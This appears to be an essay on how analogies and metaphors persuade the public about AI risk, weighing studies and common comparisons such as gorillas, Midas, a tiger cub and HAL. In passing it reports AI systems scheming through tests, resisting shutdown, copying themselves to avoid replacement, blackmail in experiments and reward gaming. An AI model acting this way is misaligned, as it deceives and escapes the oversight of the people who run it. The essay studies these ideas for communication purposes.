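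A smaller German replication is largely inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported replicating the original effect. But they left out the answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, about a quarter of the total, and tested for an effect in only one direction. When they scored the answers as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

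The metaphor probably has some effect, but closer to 5 to 8 percentage points than 18. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a single metaphor could produce bigger differences than those between Democrats and Republicans. Their later data contradict this, since Republicans in their 2015 paper were 10 to 20 points more likely than other people to choose enforcement.

The studies more consistently found that people don't notice the influence. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* found that metaphors affected even people who couldn't remember them, and the 2015 data showed the same. This can help a speaker persuade, but it is also a reason for care, because listeners can't easily correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

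The two teams never agreed about the plain version, which called crime a "problem". Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that the word isn't neutral, and people they asked to rate the wording said it made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did. Their point is fair for a theory of how metaphors work, but a campaigner is usually choosing between an analogy and a plain statement, so the useful comparison is between those two, whether or not the plain statement is neutral.

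### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, so they give a better idea of the usual effect than a single experiment can. Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) compared metaphors with literal wording and found a correlation of 0.07 with attitude change, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect match. A later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09. Both effects are small, but that is normal for changes in the wording of a persuasive message.

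Sopory and Dillard found a much bigger correlation, 0.42, under the best conditions, when the message used a single metaphor without extending it, the metaphor was new to the audience and came early, and the target was familiar. The last condition is a problem for anyone explaining AI risk, because people tend to use an analogy when the target is unfamiliar. Metaphors may work better with familiar targets because a listener who knows little about the target has nothing to compare with the source.

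Sopory and Dillard also compared six explanations of why metaphors persuade, including that they are enjoyable and that they leave people less able to argue back. The best-supported explanation was that a metaphor helps people organise the information in a message. This fits the fact that metaphors work better near the beginning of a message, before the listener has organised the information in some other way.

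*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. It excluded the 2011 crime experiments, which had no literal version. The overall effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by how widely individual answers vary. At that size, if one person who read the metaphor and one who read the literal version were picked at random, the metaphor reader would be further towards the metaphor's conclusion about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

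They distinguished metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A journalist who writes that two candidates are "neck and neck" is using metaphorical words. One who covers an election entirely in terms of who is ahead is using a metaphorical concept, treating the election as a race even without any racing vocabulary. Full analogies are closer to metaphorical concepts because they apply a whole pattern to the target.

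| Effect on | Metaphorical words | Metaphorical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes combined | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Attitudes, including policy preferences | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Intentions to act | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effect of 0.22 for concepts may overstate the effect of analogies. An article about who is winning an election contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies, so some of the effect could come from the content instead of the comparison. The effect of concepts was also half as big for topics in science and education, which included climate change, as for other topics. Studies in journals found an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations and other work. This gap suggests that weak results are less likely to reach a journal, though it could be due to chance.

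The figures for beliefs come from fewer studies than those for attitudes and are less precise, but they suggest that a metaphor can change what people think is true with little effect on which policies they support. There is no good evidence that it changes what people intend to do, so a campaigner who wants them to call Congress will need more than a metaphor.

### Using an analogy to answer somebody

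People also use analogies to rebut each other, as in the objection that used-car salesmen also lie. This rebuttal analogy applies the reasoning in "Chatbots lie, so we could lose control of AI" to a case where the conclusion is plainly false. The other person then has to say what is different about AI, which is a reasonable request.

A rebuttal analogy works through the same steps as any other analogy and can fail at the same points. If a listener compares AI to a used-car salesman, an advocate could reply that the salesman can't copy himself a million times or out-plan the police. This difference blocks the rebuttal and supplies the causal step missing from the original argument. So a rebuttal analogy can improve a conversation if both people treat it as a question.

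Rebutting someone with an analogy risks making them look silly. A speaker might accept that in a televised debate, where the audience is somebody else, but on a doorstep the opponent is also the person the speaker is trying to persuade. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors had almost no effect on how competent or decent a speaker seemed, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.02, and made the speaker seem very slightly more dynamic (0.06). But those averages cover metaphors in general, most of which don't mock anybody's reasoning, so they are weak evidence that a speaker can use one as a put-down without looking worse.

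An analogy is less likely to offend if it is aimed at a general claim rather than at the listener. An advocate can say "People said that about seat belts" instead of "That's like refusing to wear a seat belt". Neither comparison proves anything about AI until someone checks whether the two cases match.

### The comparisons people already make

Most listeners already have some picture of AI before an advocate offers an analogy. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few gaps, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. The sample closely matched the national population on gender, ethnicity, education and age.

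Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief, a god and a friend. They also scored each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI sound. To score humanness, they had a language model judge whether "he" or "it" fitted better in a sentence such as "It is a teacher".

Americans generally described AI as warm and competent. Over the period, their metaphors' scores rose 34% for human-likeness and 41% for warmth. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, since people who already distrust AI may call it a thief for that reason.

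These pictures can interfere with an advocate's analogy. A listener who thinks of AI as a tool like a hammer has no parallel for the claim that an AI system might resist being switched off, because a hammer has no goals. Comparing AI to a thief does suggest goals and a need to stop it, but it leads to worries about stolen work and lost jobs instead of loss of control. An advocate could take a few seconds to ask what the listener thinks AI is like before using an analogy, since the answer might show that the planned one will clash with what the listener already believes.

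The answers are more than two years old, and AI systems now do much longer tasks with less supervision, so fewer people may still think of AI as a tool. The question was also about how AI works, not whether it is dangerous. Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can change people's behaviour without their knowing, but those experiments measured opinions about a fictional city, and later tests found much weaker effects.

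### Human-like wording and an outright warning

Critics often worry that describing AI in human terms, by saying it "thinks" or "decides", misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what people believe. The analysis included 815 Americans who had no background in computer science and had passed a reading test.

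Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered more questions. Four groups read neutral explanations of either chatbot technology or the recommendation systems used by companies such as Netflix. For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human terms and another read a version that didn't. For example, one text said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

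The researchers compared the groups on 13 measures, including who is to blame for AI's mistakes, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it would replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For chatbots alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control. There was weak evidence of an effect on the last measure, whether AI could match human teachers.

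A fifth group of 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (with a Bayes factor of 37).

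A Bayes factor of 147,000 means the change was almost certainly real, but not that it was large. The researchers compared this group's answers before and after reading, without a control group, so some of the change could be a demand effect. The result on safety testing is even less certain, because the questions before and after were different and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set led people to give more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

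The most important result for advocates may be that the evidence was inconclusive on whether the warning made people more worried about losing control of AI, even though that was one of the dangers it described. On worry about AI replacing human work, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7. The articles seem to have made people gloomier about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the specific claim most short scripts try to get across. However, with only 97 people, the study could have missed a real change.

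The result for human-like wording is weak evidence about full analogies. Swapping "think" for "mechanisms" gives the reader no source to retrieve and no new relation to carry over, so structure-mapping gives no reason to expect a large effect. Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphorical words had very little effect overall. An analogy that explains why a system would resist being switched off adds a reason, which might persuade listeners or give them something to reject. Hou and colleagues didn't test an analogy by itself. Their warning articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, but made so many other claims that it's impossible to separate the comparison's effect from theirs.

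The result also doesn't show that human-like wording is harmless. The researchers note that its effects could build up over years of reading, and a description can be misleading even if it doesn't immediately change anyone's answers. But for the purpose of persuasion, an advocate probably doesn't need to worry about whether to say that a system "wants" something or "is trained to pursue" it.

Even a good analogy would be hard to test. By a rough calculation, a simple experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the average in Brugman and colleagues' analysis, or about 325 for an effect of 0.22. A campaigner who tries each of two analogies on 50 passers-by will learn almost nothing about which is more persuasive, but may well find out which people misunderstand.

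## The analogies used for AI risk and where each one fails

Maas's *AI is Like…*, a survey for lawyers and policymakers, lists 55 analogies that people have applied to AI, including a brain, a slave, the new electricity, a weapon of mass destruction and a blurry JPEG of the web. Only a handful appear regularly in short explanations of the danger. Each of these covers one or two steps of the argument and the speaker has to supply the rest, so it helps to know which steps an analogy covers as well as where it fails.

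### Gorillas

Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks in *Human Compatible* whether people could stay in charge alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, comparing people to gorillas and the machines to humans. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. An earlier version of the comparison appears in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where opponents of machinery warn that people will end up ranking no higher beside machines than animals do beside people.

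Carlsmith uses the same comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He admits that the logic is far from airtight.

The gorilla comparison makes the ability and control steps easy to grasp. It also shows that a stronger species can ruin a weaker one without hating it, since a farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against the gorillas in it.

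AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists objections to the argument's first premise, that people dominate other animals mainly because they think better. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no power over people. Human dominance may also depend less on individual intelligence than on culture, which lets people store what they learn and pass it on. The objection about culture is the best of these, but it isn't very reassuring, because AI systems learn from the same written culture and a company can copy a trained system thousands of times.

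Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but have gained little from it.

The main weakness of comparing AI and humans to humans and apes is that apes did not create humans. *The best lay argument is not a simple English Yud essay*, a post about explaining AI risk to the public, criticises a version that asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, and a reader raised this objection in reply. Apes never chose what our ancestors would want, tested them, or held back the ones that behaved badly, while AI companies try to do all of this with their systems. The post suggests asking instead whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists. That question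 is easier to follow, but it hides the difference instead of addressing it.

An advocate can reply that making something protects you only if you can decide what it will pursue, which nobody can yet do reliably. This is a good reply, but it belongs to the step of the argument about AI's goals, which the gorilla analogy does not support.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points to another difference: chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, while people can already work out some facts about any future intelligence. For example, its parts couldn't exchange signals faster than light, and they would probably compete for limited resources. This is true, but knowing an opponent's limits isn't enough to beat it. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still lose to a champion. Vinding's point matters more for preparation, because we can at least try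 to plan for AI, which gorillas couldn't do for humans.

### Aliens who give notice

In a November 2013 talk at a London art gallery, Russell asked an audience of mostly retired non-scientists to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He writes that "pandemonium" wouldn't begin to describe the reaction, yet people had barely responded to the expected arrival of superhuman AI. In a later talk, he showed an imaginary email exchange in which humanity answers the aliens with an out-of-office message.

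A listener who thinks dangerous AI is decades away may decide it's too soon to worry. The comparison to first contact with aliens suggests that a long warning is a reason to start preparing. Holden Karnofsky writes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that planning for AI far beyond human ability is so much like planning for first contact that it "barely feels like an analogy".

The main difference between AI and aliens, as Russell himself points out, is that people have some say over AI. Chatbots have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which aliens wouldn't have read. An advocate can answer that a system may pick up human manners without human aims. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be capable of perfect etiquette whatever their aims.

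The alien analogy also makes people think of film villains. A speaker who only wants to make the point about time can use Russell's tamer asteroid analogy. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem. This analogy is flawed too, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can calculate the course AI will take.

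### King Midas and the genie

The gorilla and alien analogies don't explain why a machine would do something its makers didn't want. The story of King Midas explains this better. He asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Midas stands for whoever sets a machine's objective, and his food and family stand for everything that person cares about but forgot to include.

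Russell traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had concluded by 1960 that people can't define their purposes completely and correctly. Wiener's example was Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. Russell adds a modern example in which somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test its drugs.

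Many listeners know the story of a genie who grants a wish word for word and ruins the wisher. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives an everyday version, in which someone looking for water is told there is some in the cells of the eggplant. Human requests always leave things out, but people cope because they share a lot of background and ask when they aren't sure.

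Chatbots have made the genie analogy much less convincing. In an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie hurls her out. A chatbot asked for help would suggest calling the fire brigade. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* includes the objection that language models are "safe-ish genies that do what you intend", so people who used the genie story should change their minds. It also includes the reply from Yudkowsky and his colleagues, "The genie knows but doesn't care". They say they never doubted that an AI could understand what people want, only that it would care.

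That reply may well be right about AI, but it no longer fits the story of Midas, who suffered because a power did exactly what he said. A genie who understands the wish perfectly but has other plans poses a different problem, and a listener who pictures Midas will prepare for the wrong one. The Networking Nerd's *AI Isn’t a Genie, It’s an Intern* proposes replacing the genie with an intern. An intern who gets things wrong mostly needs clearer instructions and someone to check the work, so this analogy leads to a much less alarming conclusion.

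The genie analogy still partly holds, though. According to Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies*, AI still can't grasp the vast unstated context that makes a request sensible. Midas also remains a good description of training. The robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards did what its score rewarded. A speaker who uses the Midas analogy should therefore compare Midas's wish to the score that engineers use in training, not to the request that a user types.

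Good behaviour from today's chatbots doesn't settle what later systems will do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes current models quite positively but still expresses great worry about future ones, partly because engineers may also have to deal with faults that are hard to detect.

### The eight-year-old heir

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) uses a story to illustrate faults that are hard to detect. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire an adult to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make. There are no CVs or references, so the child must rely on an interview or a work trial.

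Some candidates are saints who want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy today, or schemers who want the money. The child could ask them all to explain their plans, but wouldn't be able to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. If the child chose the adult whose decisions were most like their own, a trillion dollars would be managed with an eight-year-old's judgement. A schemer could pass even a long trial by behaving well until it was over.

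The story supports the narrow but important conclusion that passing a test is weak evidence about a candidate's motives when the candidate is much cleverer than the examiner. The first four rows of the table below follow Cotra's own account of what each part of the story represents.

| In the story | In AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The child | People training a very capable system | Well, if the system knows much more than they do |
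| Hiring | Training, which finds a system that performs well | Partly. Hiring picks a finished adult, while training shapes the system |
| Judging candidates by what they do | Judging systems by their outputs | Fairly well. Researchers can look inside a system but understand little of what they find |
| Schemers after the money | Systems that behave well in training so they can pursue another goal later | Disputed |
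| No trusted adult | Researchers who can set AI systems to check one another | Badly, unless the systems cooperate against them |
| One decision that hands over everything | Companies releasing a series of systems and learning from each | Badly, unless the dangerous ones arrive too quickly |

The row about schemers matters most. Listeners already know that some adults want money, so they accept the schemers without asking for evidence. But a trained system doesn't start with an adult's ambitions. Cotra reports that optimists think the story credits machines with too many human traits. They expect advanced systems to act more like tools, or out of habit, without any long-term goals.

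In her account, the pessimists answer that making long-term plans is a simple way to do well at difficult tasks, so training will tend to produce systems that make them. She also gives an example that involves no people. If every object of some kind in the training pictures is red, a neural network will usually learn to recognise the colour, where a person would learn the shape. The network scores perfectly either way, and the mistake shows up only when somebody presents an object of another colour. The example shows that a perfect score may not reveal what a system has learned, though this mistake is a long way from scheming.

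Cotra offers the story only as a way to convey intuitions. Karnofsky retells it in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, where he also rejects the view that we are doomed if powerful AI arrives before anyone has solved the alignment problem. A person can accept everything the story shows about testing and still think that people will avoid disaster.

### Evolution and the taste for sweetness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to explain something the heir's story doesn't, which is where a machine would get goals of its own. They do this most prominently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a liking for sweet food helped because it led them to food that gave them energy. Their descendants now drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. In this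 analogy, evolution stands for training, surviving descendants for the score that training optimises, and the sweet tooth for whatever the system ends up pursuing.

Cotra gives a version of the analogy that doesn't involve chemistry. Friendship and useful skills once helped people raise children, and people now care about their friends and careers even when these don't lead to more descendants.

Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can inspect what they've made and train it again. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, also argues that people learn throughout their lives, so a modern person is more like a new system trained on different experiences than an ancient person trained on the savannah and then moved to a supermarket. If so, the sweet tooth is a poor example of a system that behaves well in training and badly after release.

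The evolution analogy still supports a weaker claim, that a process can reward one thing for a very long time and produce creatures that want something else. Even critics of AI analogies tend to accept it as proof that this is possible. They deny that it shows how likely the same result is with AI, and they're right, because nobody can work out a probability from a single case. A speaker who uses the analogy should therefore say that an AI "could" end up with the wrong goals. The analogy won't help with a listener who doesn't believe in evolution.

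### The tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared humanity to somebody raising a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The cub stands for today's AI, which is helpful and weak, and the grown tiger stands for what AI may become. A speaker can use the analogy to answer "But ChatGPT is so friendly" in about five seconds.

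*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) is an earlier analogy similar to the cub. In it, some sparrows dream of having an owl to help build their nests and look after their young. A few of them think they should learn how to tame owls before they bring one home, but they find this hard without an owl to practise on. The analogy fails here because AI developers have plenty of weaker systems to practise on.

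The tiger cub analogy assumes that AI will become dangerous as it develops, which the listener might doubt. People know how tiger cubs turn out because they have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, made this point about a similar comparison with baby chimpanzees. He asked why the speaker hadn't chosen a golden retriever. A golden retriever puppy also grows much stronger, but it becomes a family pet.

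The best reply is to ask how golden retrievers became so gentle. People bred dogs for thousands of years, could see how each litter turned out, and were in charge throughout. AI developers are also selecting for good behaviour, but much faster and with less idea of what they're getting, and they may not stay in charge. This reply improves the argument, but it takes up most of the minute and shifts the conversation to dog breeding.

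The tiger cub analogy may also lead listeners to wait too long for visible signs of danger, which an adult tiger shows but an AI might not. Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. A man who helped clean up the site of Treadwell's death said that Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AI will be the reverse, something nonhuman in a human costume, because companies train their systems to seem human.

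### Bombs and germs

Hinton compares an AI takeover to a nuclear war because everyone would lose, so rival countries share an interest in preventing it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on their arsenals. The analogy is weaker on two points. Both of those governments knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, whereas governments today don't agree that AI could escape control. The country leading in AI also makes a great deal of money before any disaster happens. An advocate can reply that rivals don't have to agree on how likely the disaster is, as long as they agree that neither would gain from it.

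Russell uses nuclear physics to argue against people who think superhuman AI will never happen. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting that anyone hoping for power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The weakness of the analogy is that it relies on one hand-picked expert who underestimated what was possible. In Russell's own book, the scientists who launched the field of AI in 1956 made the opposite mistake, expecting significant progress on its main problems from a single summer's work.

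Some advocates prefer to compare AI to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it gets out. People who agree that AI is dangerous have argued over this comparison. One critic strongly opposed general claims such as "AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do", because they leave out all the specifics. A germ infects bodies, and doctors have vaccines and quarantine against it. Laboratories can also list dangerous germs, but nobody can yet say which AI systems belong on such a list.

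The other side answered that every explanation draws on what the listener already knows. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes people think of other things that run on chips, and some of those associations will mislead them. On this view, it's fine to say that millions of hobbyists should be free to invent programming languages but not new viruses, and then explain why AI is more like a new virus.

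The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critic willingly said that COVID-19 taught us to act early against anything that grows exponentially, and that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating what happens if it escapes their control. Both comparisons name the feature that the two cases share. *Analogy bank for AI safety* warns that merely pointing out a shared property often adds little, so the speaker still has to say what follows from it. "Once copies of a dangerous AI are out, nobody can recall them, and it's the same with a virus" takes a few seconds longer to say than "AI is like a virus" but leaves the listener much less to guess.

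### Electricity, hammers and Mars

Optimists can use analogies too. Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, calls AI the new electricity. Electricity frightened people at first, and it killed some of them. Engineers learned from the accidents and invented better insulation and fuses, and now almost every home in rich countries has electricity. If governments had halted the technology until somebody could prove it safe, people would have spent decades longer without it. The optimist concludes that we should build AI, fix the faults as they appear and ignore anyone who wants to stop.

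The optimist's comparison of AI to electricity is as vivid as the tiger cub, and much of it fits. Like electricity, AI has uses in nearly every industry, and nobody could have listed them all in advance. But electricity has no goals, so it doesn't look for a way around the fuse. If AI systems never pursue goals of their own, electricity is the better analogy, but if they do, the safeguards may not hold. A listener can't learn from either analogy whether AI systems will pursue their own goals.

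As a reader of *But AI is different* pointed out, the history of earlier technologies is a fairly good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but it would be dubious to conclude that AI can't take over all mental work just because electricity didn't.

Comparing AI to a tool such as a hammer or a sat-nav makes it seem even less dangerous, because the person using a tool is responsible for what it does. The usual reply is that engineers wrote the sat-nav's code, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a trained AI system follows. This answers part of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the system has goals, since tomatoes are also grown rather than built and have none.

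Ng also made the best-known analogy against worrying, that fearing superhuman AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell points out that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He then changes the analogy to a plan for moving the human race to Mars without considering what anybody will breathe, eat or drink on arrival. An advocate who can adapt an opponent's analogy like this doesn't need to introduce a new one, so the listener has only one to remember.

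### The film the listener has already seen

Many listeners bring their own comparison, usually *The Terminator*. Advocates tend to reply that the risk is nothing like the film. *KISS AI Safety* argues that this is a mistake. The public already has the idea of building powerful machines and losing control of them, so the speaker can accept the comparison and correct a few details. For example, the speaker can say that there wouldn't be robot skeletons and that the machines would probably make a supervirus.

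The films are a better analogy for how an AI might resist shutdown than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2*, the military AI Skynet attacks after its panicking operators try to switch it off. Many short explanations of AI risk leave out this kind of resistance.

The films get other important things wrong. Their machines are at war with humanity and look menacing, so viewers learn to expect hatred and metal skulls. The human resistance also has a chance of winning, which a film needs but people may not have in reality. Worst for an advocate, the comparison is easy for a sceptic to dismiss, because everybody knows that killer robots from the future aren't real. The suggested correction doesn't help much, since a listener who has just rejected the robots may not find a supervirus any more believable.

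HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better fit. It kills four of the five astronauts on board to stop them from interfering with its mission, but the survivor switches it off. Russell remarks that the survivor presumably succeeds to keep the plot interesting, because a truly superintelligent HAL would have won. He also illustrates HAL's reasoning with a simpler example that has no spaceship or villain. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But fewer people have heard of this example, and younger listeners may not know HAL either.

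Some critics think the storytelling itself is the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a July 2025 lecture in London in which Hinton said a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. The article counters that, in the transcripts, a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal, and it likens Hinton's account to a ghost story. Describing a real experiment this way, without mentioning the instructions, makes it easier to dismiss as science fiction.

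When a listener says "That's science fiction", advocates often answer that many real things appeared in fiction first. H. G. Wells, for example, wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But he also wrote about a time machine and an invasion from Mars, so the example shows only that appearing in a novel isn't evidence either way. The reply is still worth making, because the listener is treating the risk's appearance in fiction as evidence against it.

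Another answer is that serious scientists have had the same worry. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* when he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, wrote in 1965 that the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

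Experts have used the objection too. A report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence said that, "unlike in the movies", superhuman robots weren't on the horizon and probably weren't even possible. Russell complains that the report gave no arguments or evidence for this. He compares it to cancer biologists announcing that they always knew there would never be a cure.

Quoting Turing and Good on a doorstep may sound like trying to win an argument. It's probably more useful to agree that people have made films about dangerous AI and ask which part couldn't happen. The listener might say that machines will never be that clever, that they can't want anything, or that someone would pull the plug. Each is a real objection to a particular step in the reasoning, and the speaker can answer it without mentioning robots again.

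### Should advocates use analogies at all?

Barnett's criticism applies to AI analogies in general, not just the ones about chimpanzees and golden retrievers. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which compares seven analogies, cites him for the view that they can mislead. He argues that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that some speakers intend them as arguments. An analogy gives the listener the impression that somebody has a detailed, credible model of how future AI will behave, when often nobody does. The tiger cub analogy, for example, seems to describe how AI develops but is based only on knowledge of tigers.

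He also thinks that advocates choose their comparisons for the mood they create. They quickly find fault with comparing AI to a toaster or a mapping app, but accept comparing it to aliens. In his experience, people on forums about AI risk object much more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than to aliens, even though they know animals like dogs from experience and have never met an alien. He would like people to rely far less on analogies and to argue directly about how AI systems work.

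One reply is that Barnett didn't avoid analogies himself. To show what he expected, he described AIs as born into our society, shaped by us and providing friendship to hundreds of millions of people. A critic said that this makes readers think of children, who mostly grow up to be decent, and so introduces a comforting analogy without admitting it. Barnett answered that the passage was meant to be evocative, not to present an argument, and added a note to the essay saying so. That is a fair defence, but an advocate who compares AI to a tiger cub could use it too.

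Others defended comparing AI to an alien. They said people mainly take the comparison to mean that we have no idea what AI will do, so it is less likely to make them overconfident than a comparison with today's chatbots. Barnett doubted this because the word "alien" makes him think of a Hollywood species bent on extermination, but he conceded that he couldn't prove what it brings to mind for other people.

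A more practical reply is that newcomers need something concrete. Most people don't enjoy abstract reasoning, and if the worried side alone gives up analogies, listeners will hear only the comparison with electricity. The critic who had noticed the hidden comparison with children also asked Barnett for a short, vivid message without analogies, and doubted that anybody could write one. That seems too pessimistic. The robot vacuum cleaner example is short and fairly vivid, and it isn't an analogy, because it describes a real machine. A listener doesn't have to judge whether a machine is enough like a tiger, but can still ask whether a far more capable system would go wrong in the same way.

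Some comparisons will be hard to avoid, so another suggestion is to offer them in pairs. The speaker gives the analogy they find most apt, then a plausible rival, and explains why AI is closer to the first or where it falls between them. This is useful because, according to *Analysis of key AI analogies*, no precedent comes close to matching AI on all of the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, and relying on one comparison leads to blind spots.

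Pairs have a cost, however. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors persuaded best when a message used only one, so a speaker who adds a second may be more honest and less convincing. The second one also takes time, though perhaps not much:

Raising an AI is a bit like raising a tiger cub, because it's friendly now and will get much stronger. It's arguably more like raising a puppy, because we choose how it behaves. The puppy analogy fails because we could always see how dogs turned out, and nobody can reliably do that with AI yet.

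That takes about twenty seconds to say, and it gives a listener who disagrees a specific point to dispute, namely whether people can tell how an AI has turned out.

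## How far one hearing of the argument shifts opinion

Campaigners and researchers have argued to people that AI poses risks and then asked whether they were more worried. The messages ranged from a single sentence to an hour-long public event. Most raised concern a little immediately afterwards, but only one of the studies below included a later check on whether the change had lasted.

### One argument each for 500 people

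*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes four polls of the American public that Grace and Nathan Young ran for the research group AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round.

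In that round, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which could be luck. If the people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur about one time in fifteen.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Like the others, it was headed as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. This is a clever control because readers get the same hint about what the researchers expect, without any reasoning about the risk. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the control at getting people to raise their estimates. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

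That may be too pessimistic. If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument, so a typical one would have moved nine people up and seven down. With so few readers per argument, a useless text can easily outscore a couple of good ones by chance. But the 1.3 points should not get much weight either, because the figure leaves out the people who read about music without subtracting whatever change they showed, so it doesn't isolate what the reasoning added.

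### Why "compelling" is the wrong question

Participants rated the music argument third most compelling. One reader of the results suggested that this was because it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. A participant could sincerely rate it highly without becoming more worried about extinction.

The average rating for each of the eleven arguments was between 2 and 3 out of 5, and ratings were only loosely related to changes in estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. If a campaigner asks friends which of two scripts is more compelling, the friends may pick the better-written one even if the other would change more minds.

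The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button showing a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. Somebody who answers 31% and then 34% on a slider may not have changed their mind.

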